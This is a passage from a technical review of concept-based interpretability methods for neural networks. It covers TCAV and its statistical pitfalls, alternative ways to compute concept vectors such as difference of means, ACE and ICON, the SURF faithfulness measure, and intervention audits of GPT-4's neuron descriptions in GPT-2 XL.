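and use a two-sided t-test to decide whether the mean differs from 0.5. They also halve the p-value required for significance, a Bonferroni correction for testing more than one hypothesis. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test removed it.

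A statistically significant effect can still be small. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean score of 0.52 gives t ≈ 4.5, well above the usual threshold of about 2. The concept would pass the test even though it raises the logit for only 52% of the photographs on average.

Many of the published scores come from relative CAVs, for which the analyst replaces the random pictures with pictures of related concepts. For example, the CAVs for brown hair and black hair point in similar directions, and training a classifier to separate pictures of brown hair from pictures of black hair isolates the difference. A relative CAV for stripes might compare striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones. A high score then means that moving towards stripes and away from dots and meshes raises the zebra logit, and part of that rise could come from moving away from dots.

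### Fire engines, aprons and planted captions

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and the later Inception V3. Many results were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines, for example, and Siberian huskies mattered for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried, which fits earlier visualisations in which a neuron's picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. Other results pointed to bias. Nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race, but "female" was highly relevant to the apron class, and one racial group was relevant to ping-pong balls.

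To check that the vectors matched their labels, the team sorted new pictures by similarity to a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the example pictures of CEOs included suits and ties. The vector therefore reflected something in its examples, but it is unclear whether that was the idea of a chief executive or just the clothing.

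For a stricter check, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy on pictures without captions, and the TCAV score for the image concept was also high. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the score rose as the captions became less reliable.

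This agreement is much closer than people achieved with saliency maps of the same networks. The standard is only approximate, though, because a network that classifies accurately without captions might still rely on the caption when there is one.

The team also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, aneurysms had a relatively high score, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and a doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell it to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

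The aneurysm score doesn't fully explain these mistakes. TCAV measures the effect on one logit at a time, in this case the logit for grade 1, but the prediction depends on which logit is highest. A step towards aneurysms would move a photograph into grade 2 only if it raised the grade 2 logit more than the grade 1 logit.

### Replacing the classifier with a difference of means

Training hundreds of classifiers takes time, and the result depends on settings such as the strength of regularisation. A simpler CAV is the mean activation on the concept examples minus the mean activation on the random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau trace this method to a 2019 dissertation by Martin and cite a measurement in which it was about 46 times faster on average. In their own comparison on tabular data, it also varied least between runs for a given amount of compute.

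Several other methods give the same direction. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples instead of the mean of the random ones. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that this changes only the vector's length, which doesn't affect the TCAV score because the score depends only on signs. The paper also shows that, when the two sets are the same size, ridge regression approaches this direction as regularisation becomes strong.

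Researchers use similar vectors in language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) computed vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "poetry" and "secrecy". For each word, the researchers asked a model to talk about it, recorded the model's activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 baseline words.

Subtracting the mean activations of the two sets is faster than training a classifier, and it can also give a better direction, because a classifier's direction can be wrong even when it separates the examples perfectly. Suppose that stripes raise the activation of a layer's first neuron by 1 and leave the second unchanged, while brightness raises both equally. Three random photographs have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three striped photographs of matching brightness have (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). Subtracting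 the second activation from the first gives 0 for every random photograph and 1 for every striped one, so a classifier trained to maximize the gap between the sets will produce the CAV (0.71, −0.71). The means of the two sets are (2, 2) and (3, 2), and their difference is (1, 0), which is the effect of stripes.

Suppose the logit for some class falls as the second neuron's activation rises and doesn't depend on the first, so its gradient is always (0, −1). Stripes can't affect this logit. But the derivative along the classifier's CAV is 0.71 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum. The derivative along the difference of means is zero.

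Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call signals such as brightness in this example distractors. Their pattern-based CAV avoids the problem by reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label t from the activations a, it predicts the activations from the label, as a ≈ t·h + b. The best-fitting direction is

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For yes-or-no labels, they prove that this reduces to the difference of means, so their main contribution in that case is to explain why an existing method works better. The formula also allows other assumptions, such as that only a few neurons carry the concept.

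They tested the idea on computer-generated birds in ten classes. One part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each class, and the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part to identify the class. The scores for that part should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier-based CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. In a third network, ResNet18, every method did equally well.

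Pahde and colleagues also compared the vectors with the change in activations when they added a concept to an image. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the pattern-based vector was closer to this change, but the classifier was better at distinguishing images with the concept from images without it. They therefore recommend classifiers when the question is only whether a concept is present. A weakness of the difference of means is that it would also have included brightness if the striped photographs had been brighter on average than the random ones.

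### Concepts that come in degrees

Size and texture are hard to describe as present or absent. In breast cancer, pathologists give higher grades to tissue with larger cell nuclei. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the classifier with a least-squares regression. They measured the nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue and found the direction v for which v · f_l(x) best predicts the measurement. The derivative along v shows how a network that detects tumours responds to an increase in a measurement such as nuclear area.

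They also proposed a score, Br, that doesn't treat all positive derivatives alike:

Br = R² × (mean of the derivatives / standard deviation of the derivatives)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. In the zebra example, the derivatives have a mean of 0.285 and a standard deviation of about 0.376, so with an R² of 0.5, Br would be about 0.38. Graziani and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the largest has a size of 1. Contrast, a texture measure, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so it pushed the network towards "tumour". Correlation, another texture measure, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so its effect was in the opposite direction and more consistent.

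Br also reduces the scores of concepts that the regression fits badly. One measure of nuclear shape, the Euler coefficient, had such an unstable fit that its vectors might have been random, and its Br was close to zero. But Br doesn't measure the size of an effect either. If every derivative were a thousand times smaller, the mean and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and Br would stay the same.

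### Finding concepts automatically

Analysts can test only the concepts they think of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with ACE, a method that extracts candidate concepts from photographs of the class. ACE cuts each photograph into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then passes each segment through the network and groups segments with similar activations. It discards outliers, such as a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van. Each remaining group serves as the example set for an ordinary TCAV test.

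Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception V3. The most important concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the training photographs for this class, and 48 contained a jersey. An analyst who tested only balls and hoops would have missed the importance of jerseys.

The groups also made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Removing the five most important concepts from photographs the network had classified correctly made it misclassify more than 80% of them, which is evidence that the network uses these concepts. The researchers also scattered segments from a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network still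 recognised more than 80% of these images, so it needed little information about how the parts fit together.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, distinguishes two main families of discovery methods. The first, which includes ACE, groups similar activations, and the centres of the groups can serve as CAVs. The second uses matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations by combining a small number of directions in different amounts. In both families, a person usually still has to inspect and name the results, which carries the same risks as describing a neuron from its strongest examples.

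In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) criticise ACE's generic segments for mixing features together. Their system instead starts by generating phrases for each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses an image-segmentation model to find the matching regions. It keeps phrases that occur often enough and whose regions cover the object well, then builds a difference-of-means CAV for each. Every concept has a name from the start, but the system can't find a pattern that nobody has a phrase for. The preference for regions on the object could also hide a network's reliance on the background, which is the kind of mistake an analyst would most want to find.

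### What a high score means

Suppose "striped" has a TCAV score of 0.9 for zebras and passes the significance test. This means a tiny step along the CAV at the chosen layer would raise the zebra logit for 90% of the photographs tested. It doesn't mean that stripes account for 90% of the prediction, or that they matter more than a concept with a score of 0.7, because that concept's derivatives could be larger. The score also doesn't show that the network would stop classifying a zebra as a zebra if its stripes were removed, since a derivative may not predict the effect of so large a change.

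"Striped" is the analyst's label for the example pictures. Nicolson and colleagues note that applying this label to the vector assumes that the vector encodes only stripes, when it may also encode a related concept. Until someone has checked this, it is safer to read the score as sensitivity to whatever distinguishes those pictures from the comparison set.

The TCAV score also depends on which pictures the analyst tests. Kim and colleagues made small changes to other pictures, including one of random noise, so that the network classified them as zebras. The distribution of TCAV scores for these pictures differed from that for real zebras. A score computed from ordinary photographs of zebras therefore may not apply to every picture that the network classifies as a zebra.

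The network may still use stripes even if the score is near 0.5. They might raise the logit for half of the photographs and lower it for the other half, for example if their effect depends on the background. The layer might also represent stripes in a way that no single direction captures. For such cases, Wenkmann and Garreau describe an extension by Crabbé and van der Schaar that represents a concept as a region of the activation space instead of a vector.

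## How stable and how specific concept activation vectors are

Two analysts who apply TCAV to the same network with the same concept pictures can get different scores because they draw different random pictures. If one gets 0.7 and the other 0.5, they will disagree about whether the concept has any effect. Drawing more pictures or averaging more runs can resolve this disagreement, but it doesn't help if the vector called "striped" also encodes something other than stripes. The score will then be repeatable but won't measure the effect of stripes alone.

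### How much the vector and the score vary

Wenkmann and Garreau study the variation that comes from the random pictures. They increase the number of random pictures, N, and keep the concept pictures fixed because labelled examples are scarce. Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50 per concept.

The result is easiest to derive for the difference of means. The mean activation on the concept pictures is the same in every run, so only the mean over the N random pictures varies. If the activation of neuron j has variance σ_j² across random pictures, its mean over N independent pictures has variance σ_j²/N. Adding these up over the layer's m neurons gives the variance of the whole vector:

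Var(v) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_m²) / N

Using ten times as many random pictures therefore divides the variance by 10 and the typical deviation by √10, or about 3.2.

Logistic regression, a common choice of classifier, has no such simple formula, but Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for it. As N grows, the random pictures far outnumber the concept pictures, and the classifier's intercept falls to compensate. The proof assumes that the weights settle at a limit, which the researchers checked in experiments. The weights' remaining deviation from that limit comes from an average over N independent pictures, so its variance is proportional to 1/N. The researchers also computed 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, using networks for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in every network.

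The derivative along a CAV is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate as the CAV's. But in most of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, which Wenkmann and Garreau attribute largely to photographs whose derivative is close to zero.

Suppose the derivative is clearly positive for 60% of the zebra photographs and clearly negative for 20%, and would be exactly zero for the other 20% if the vector were at its limit. The small remaining error in the vector determines the sign for that last group, however large N is. If these photographs have similar gradients, their signs flip together, and the score is 0.8 in about half of the runs and 0.6 in the rest. The sign of a derivative that is only close to zero would eventually stabilize, but perhaps only with far more random pictures than anyone uses.

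Averaging does stabilise the TCAV score, because the variance of a mean over s independent runs falls as 1/s. In the example, averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among many runs, with a modest N in each, to get a stable score. For a stable vector, which someone might need to steer a model, they recommend the difference of means with as many random pictures as is practical. The number of pictures needed varies with the network, the layer and the software, so analysts have to work it out for each setup.

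Because the concept pictures stay fixed, these results leave out the uncertainty about which pictures the analyst happened to collect. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples. For the difference of means they get

Cov(v) = Σ_concept / n + Σ_random / N

where n is the number of concept pictures and each Σ is the covariance of the activations in that set. With 30 concept pictures, the first term stays the same however many random pictures the analyst adds. The spread between runs that share their concept pictures therefore understates how much the vector would change if another analyst had collected the examples.

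### The choice of comparison pictures

Adding more random comparison pictures brings the CAV closer to a limit, but that limit depends on the kind of pictures used. When the CAV is computed as the difference between the mean activations for the concept and comparison pictures, changing the comparison pictures affects it as directly as changing the concept pictures.

For example, suppose an analyst illustrates stripes with photographs of striped fabric. If the comparison photographs show animals and landscapes, the CAV will encode both fabric and stripes, because the two sets differ in both. If the comparison photographs show plain fabric, the sets differ mainly in the stripes. Both vectors can be stable, and both would carry the label "striped". Schnoor and colleagues consider the usual choice of comparison pictures rather arbitrary and think earlier work largely overlooked its influence.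 They also show that someone can deliberately manipulate a CAV, and with it the TCAV scores.

### Scores that differ between layers

It is hard to tell from real photographs whether a CAV has picked up the wrong thing, because nobody knows exactly which concepts the network uses. Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image shows four simple objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles". An image with striped circles and plain triangles doesn't belong to that class, so to be accurate, a network has to recognise which properties belong to the same object. The standard network was 99.98% accurate on images it hadn't seen in training.

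They first examined whether CAVs for one concept at two layers are equivalent. Let f be the function that turns the earlier layer's activations a into the later layer's. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if adding v₁ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input

A single neuron shows the difficulty. Suppose f turns negative numbers into zero and v₁ = 1. When a = 2, adding v₁ raises the output from 2 to 3, so v₂ must be 1. When a = −0.5, the output rises from 0 to 0.5, so v₂ must be 0.5. When a = −3, the output stays at 0, so v₂ must be 0. No single v₂ fits all three inputs. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a differentiable f, consistent vectors exist only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly along v₁, which is an unlikely form for part of a network.

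Exact consistency is a very strict requirement, so its failure matters only if it changes the conclusions, as it sometimes does. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the classifiers behind the CAVs were more than 93% accurate at both. In ResNet-50, a classifier of ordinary photographs, "striped" raised the logits for tiger and leopard at a late layer but had no clear effect at earlier ones. An analyst who tested only one layer could have reported either result, depending on the layer.

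To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues compare each TCAV score with the average score of random vectors at the same layer. If p is the share of layers where the concept scores higher than the random vectors, the consistency score is

|2(p − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50, across six classes and 16 concepts. Only 5.5% of the results for Elements and 2.1% of those for ResNet-50 were even splits, but 23% and 14%, respectively, scored 0.5 or lower. Most conclusions from a single layer would therefore have held at other layers, though a substantial minority would not.

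### When one vector contains another concept

Concepts that occur together in the data can end up with similar vectors, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. They measured the cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle", which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two vectors had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two "red" vectors from different runs.

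Even the small association affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the first version, as they should. In the second version, "red" also had high scores, although a triangle's colour has no bearing on whether it is striped. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, whatever their colour, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it was unlikely to be using red.

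That accuracy is not quite conclusive, because every red object in the second version was a triangle, so the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. An image of striped red circles would test this more directly. But the CAV had a problem regardless of what the network did. Its example pictures for "red" contained only red objects, which were all triangles in that version, so they could not separate the colour from the shape.

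A short calculation shows how far the score can mislead. Suppose a logit equals a · h, where h is the layer's activation vector and a is a direction of length 1 that corresponds to concept A. The gradient is then a for every input. Suppose also that the CAV for concept B has a cosine of 0.8 with a. It can be written as

v_B = 0.8a + 0.6u

where u has length 1, is perpendicular to a, and represents the part of B that is distinct from A. The derivative of the logit along B's vector is

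a · v_B = 0.8(a · a) + 0.6(a · u) = 0.8 + 0 = 0.8

This is positive for every input, so B has a TCAV score of 1, the same as A. Yet a step along u, the part that belongs to B alone, has no effect on the logit. Because only the sign counts, a cosine of 0.1 would give the same score. The significance test wouldn't detect the problem, since B would score 1 in every run where its vector had a positive cosine with a.

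In a real network, the gradient is the same for every input only at layers with no nonlinear function after them. Every CAV scores exactly 0 or 1 at those layers, so Nicolson and colleagues leave them out. At earlier layers the gradients vary, but the component that B shares with A still moves B's score towards A's.

Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts can also be entangled. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often had negative cosine similarity. Moving along the "red" vector then also means moving away from blue and green, so a high score for "red" could partly reflect that blue or green makes the class less likely.

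### Position, and a test on skin cancer

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a block of numbers for each position in the grid. The length of a block, which Nicolson and colleagues call the spatial norm, shows how much that position can contribute to the derivative. The average norms were even across the grid when the example pictures had stripes all over. When the stripes were only on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero on the right, so the CAV represented "stripes on the left".

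An analyst can test whether a network responds to a concept wherever it appears by making vectors from example pictures that show the concept in only one place. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left of the image, the vectors for "striped" and "triangle" on the left had high scores, while the scores for the right were often no different from those of random vectors. A vector can also become specific to a location by accident, if all the example pictures show the concept in the same place.

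Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, comparing the cosine similarities between the CAVs of related concepts with what one would expect, and plotting the spatial norms. They applied these checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma, in an experiment modelled on a study by Yan and colleagues (2023). The concepts included signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, and possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the photograph.

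With random photographs as the comparison set, the classifiers behind the medical CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, often little better than guessing, even though the concept scores looked convincing. Irregular and atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many of the medical concepts agreed across layers. Using photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the sign instead raised the classifiers' accuracy to 60–75%, but it also gave opposite concepts some of the most similar vectors. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative cosines with everything else.

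Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the opposite concepts shared a comparison set. Both vectors had to separate lesions with visible vascular structures from lesions without them, which would make the vectors similar whether or not the structures were regular. The team concluded that neither set of medical CAVs gave meaningful scores, although an analyst who saw only the scores might have decided that the network reasons like a doctor.

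The classifiers for the shortcut concepts were more accurate, at 80–90%, but the checks found problems with these concepts too. The vector for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the classifiers more accurate but barely changed the uneven norms. The ruler concept had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another. The two classifiers differed in accuracy by less than 1%, so there was no good reason to trust one result over the other.

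### Dividing the credit between correlated concepts

In the calculation with concepts A and B, an analyst who also had A's vector could subtract 0.8a from B's vector and find that the rest has no effect. That requires considering the concepts together, whereas TCAV tests them one at a time. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses all the available concepts at once to estimate how much of the variance in a layer's activations each one explains, given the other concepts and the outcome the network was trained to predict. The analyst needs inputs labelled with every concept and the outcome.

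The first step, partial least squares, finds the weighted sum of neurons and the weighted sum of labels that vary together most strongly. It removes that pattern from the data and repeats the search, which gives a series of unrelated patterns. In the second step, for each pattern, ICON adds the labels to a regression one at a time, starting with the label with the largest weight. Each label gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. The labels' shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

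Suppose one of these activation patterns matches the labels for concept A exactly, and the labels for A and B correlate at 0.8. B alone would explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance, but A has the larger weight, so it comes first and explains all of it, leaving B with nothing. If B had come first, it would have received 64% and A only 36%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine how to divide shared variance, and they chose a rule that avoids false alarms. But if a network really used both concepts, the slightly weaker one would get no credit for the variance they share.

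A comparison of ICON with other methods used images generated from a known causal model with 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. Each method's error was measured on 90 networks trained for the comparison, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the true importances) to 1.

| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
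| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The errors of CAVs and probes partly reflect a difference in scale, because their scores aren't shares of variance. Comparing each method's scores at different levels of correlation avoids this problem. When the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON assigned to them rose by a factor of 1.2 at most.

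The team then added an artificial microscope border to photographs of skin lesions. They tested a network that had never seen the border in training, so it can't have learned to rely on it. The researchers raised the correlation between the border and melanoma in the labelled test photographs from 0.30 to 0.94. At every level of correlation, ICON gave the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the probe gave it up to 12% and the CAV scores stayed high and drifted. When the researchers trained networks with the border on an increasing share of melanoma photographs, the importance ICON gave it for the logit rose from about 0% to 43%, which shows that the method can detect a shortcut.

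On brain scans, where nobody knows which concepts a network actually uses, ICON indicated that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers relied mainly on the person's sex. The network was 60.0% accurate, and a new one trained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated was 53.3% accurate, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports ICON's result, although the second network also had less training data. In a network that predicts a person's age, a linear probe ranked employment status highest after age itself, while ICON gave it almost no importance. A statistical test of which concepts the prediction depended on beyond age detected three of eight, which did not include employment status and were the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

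ICON still describes what the activations contain, which is not necessarily what the network uses. Rane and colleagues look for concepts whose share persists or grows up to the logit, and they recommend confirming any finding with a separate test. The method also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly. For the age network, it left about 22% of the variance in the prediction unexplained, and it can't distinguish the effect of unlabelled concepts from that of concepts the network represents nonlinearly.

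### Faithfulness scores for concepts found automatically

Methods that discover concepts without labels, such as ACE, usually come with evidence that their explanations are faithful. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that much of this evidence is misleading. These explanations give how strongly each concept is present in an image and how important it is for a class. To check whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher needs a surrogate, a rule that calculates the network's output from the explanation.

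Earlier surrogates did much more computation than a reader could. The surrogate for ICE, a successor to ACE, uses the concept strengths to rebuild the original activations, then passes these through the network's own final layer. ConceptSHAP's surrogate trains a small neural network to do the rebuilding, which had a million parameters in Kumar and Ahuja's tests. In both cases, a good score may reflect the surrogate's computation more than the quality of the explanation. Neither surrogate uses the concepts' importances, so the importances could be completely wrong without affecting the score.

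Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion tests like the one for ACE, which covered the relevant parts of a photograph in grey. A network may misclassify the altered photograph because it was never trained on photographs with grey patches, rather than because it relied on the concept.

Their replacement, SURF, uses the simplest surrogate they could find. For each class, it multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance and adds up the results:

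estimated logit = Σ (importance of concept k × strength of concept k)

The final layer of a classifier is also a weighted sum, so a perfectly faithful explanation is possible in principle. SURF measures the error over all classes, both in the logits and in the probabilities calculated from them. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5 and 0.5, the error is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4.

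To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, made from the final layer's own weights, and replaced parts of it with random numbers. Randomising the importances raised SURF's probability error from 0 to 0.862, and randomising the concept vectors as well raised it to 0.883. ICE's measure still gave a perfect result when only the importances were random. One version of ConceptSHAP's measure ranked the explanations in the wrong order. Its surrogate predicted the same class as the network for 9% of the images with the perfect explanation and for 97.6% with the completely random one.

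They then used SURF to evaluate seven discovery methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class. The table gives the results for four of the methods.

| Method | Images for which the surrogate and the network choose the same class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (matrix factorisation) | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE (matrix factorisation) | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| HU-MCD (several directions per concept) | 99.7% | 0.384 |
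| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

All four explanations nearly always lead to the right class, which tended to earn a high score on earlier measures. But even with the best of them, the sparse autoencoder, about a fifth of the probability goes to the wrong classes, and with ICE more than three fifths does.

SURF may penalise some of these methods for using a different scale, because they calculate importances to rank the concepts, not to serve as weights in a sum. But scale can't explain all of the poor results, because the surrogate's ranking of the classes also agreed poorly with the network's. The rank correlation was 0.366 for the sparse autoencoder and at most 0.149 for the other methods.

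Another possible objection is that SURF applies concepts to images of other classes, although most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the large errors. An explanation that gets the other logits wrong can't fully account for the network's choice of "zebra", though it may be enough for someone who wants to know only what raises the zebra logit on images of zebras. SURF covers only the final layer, where a weighted sum is a natural surrogate, and Kumar and Ahuja have not yet extended it to the earlier layers where analysts usually apply TCAV.

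## Interventions that test neuron descriptions and concept vectors

If a model uses a neuron to represent a year, changing the neuron's activation should change the year the model writes next. If a vector represents honesty, adding it to the model's activations should make the replies more honest. These predictions can fail even when the neuron's description fits every input that activates it, or when a classifier perfectly separates examples of the concept from other examples.

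### How often GPT-4's descriptions were wrong

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the descriptions GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. That group of 1,700 was the top 0.6% of the model's neurons, so the audit covered the method's best results.

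Before intervening, they treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron was active on everything covered, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. To test whether it was active on anything else, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description.

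On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the description (recall). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so GPT-4's descriptions carried information, but they were often wrong. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

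A description can have a high simulation score and still contain many such errors, because the score came from only ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the mistake would almost never affect the score. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a slightly negative correlation with the simulation score (−0.1). All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range, but the result does mean that the score didn't help in choosing among the best descriptions.

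Vague wording is another problem. The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron, and more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so vagueness probably explains little of the error rate, but anyone who relied on the descriptions would have to deal with it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

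### Swapping a neuron's activation between inputs

The intervention test needs a task that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on the concept. For a neuron described as "years", the task could be to complete "The year after 2023 is". The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and then runs the 2023 prompt again with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a form that affects this task. Writing b for the prompt that receives the value and s for the one that supplies it, the swap succeeds if

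output(b, with the neuron set to its activation on s) = output(s)

The share of prompt pairs for which this holds is the swap's accuracy.

Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons. They chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task they ranked the neurons by the score of the relevant description and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to all of them. They compared the results with those from swapping neurons chosen at random, and from swapping neurons that were active on the concept's words in the test prompts and inactive on the other words.

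On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones. Descriptions of numbers did better than random, but far worse than choosing neurons by their activity on the test prompts, a method that had the advantage of using the same prompts for selection and testing. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most closely tied to the concept's words accounted for 80% of the effect, so the test can detect neurons that matter. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as the description predicted.

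A simulation score measures how predictable a neuron is, so there was little reason to expect the highest-scoring neurons to matter most. But someone who wanted to edit how a model handles verbs might use the descriptions to choose which neurons to change, and the result suggests that choosing at random would work just as well. Newer descriptions may be better, but the replacement test by Tigges and colleagues measured how well descriptions preserve the model's predictions overall. It did not test whether intervening on a neuron described as "years" can change a year in the model's output.

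### Describing what a unit does to the output

A description written only from activating inputs may fail an intervention test because it doesn't cover the feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

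They propose two ways to describe the output side. The cheaper one, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's vector v by the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores:

token scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. VocabProj uses only the model's weights and finds these tokens with a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores whatever later layers do with the feature. TokenChange intervenes on the model by setting the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

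Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the descriptions matched both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model under study continued openings such as "I think", did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

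Descriptions based on inputs usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining the methods generally did best on both. But even the better descriptions matched the right texts only 45–50% of the time for features in the neuron blocks, compared with about 66% for features in the residual stream. Telling a feature from two random ones is also a lenient test, since a vague description could pass it. The output methods can also describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, which excludes features such as one that tracks position in the text.

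The researchers compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features for which both had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different but related aspects, such as business and war, and for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. An accurate input description is therefore often an incomplete account of what the feature does, and occasionally it has no clear relation to the feature's effect on the output.

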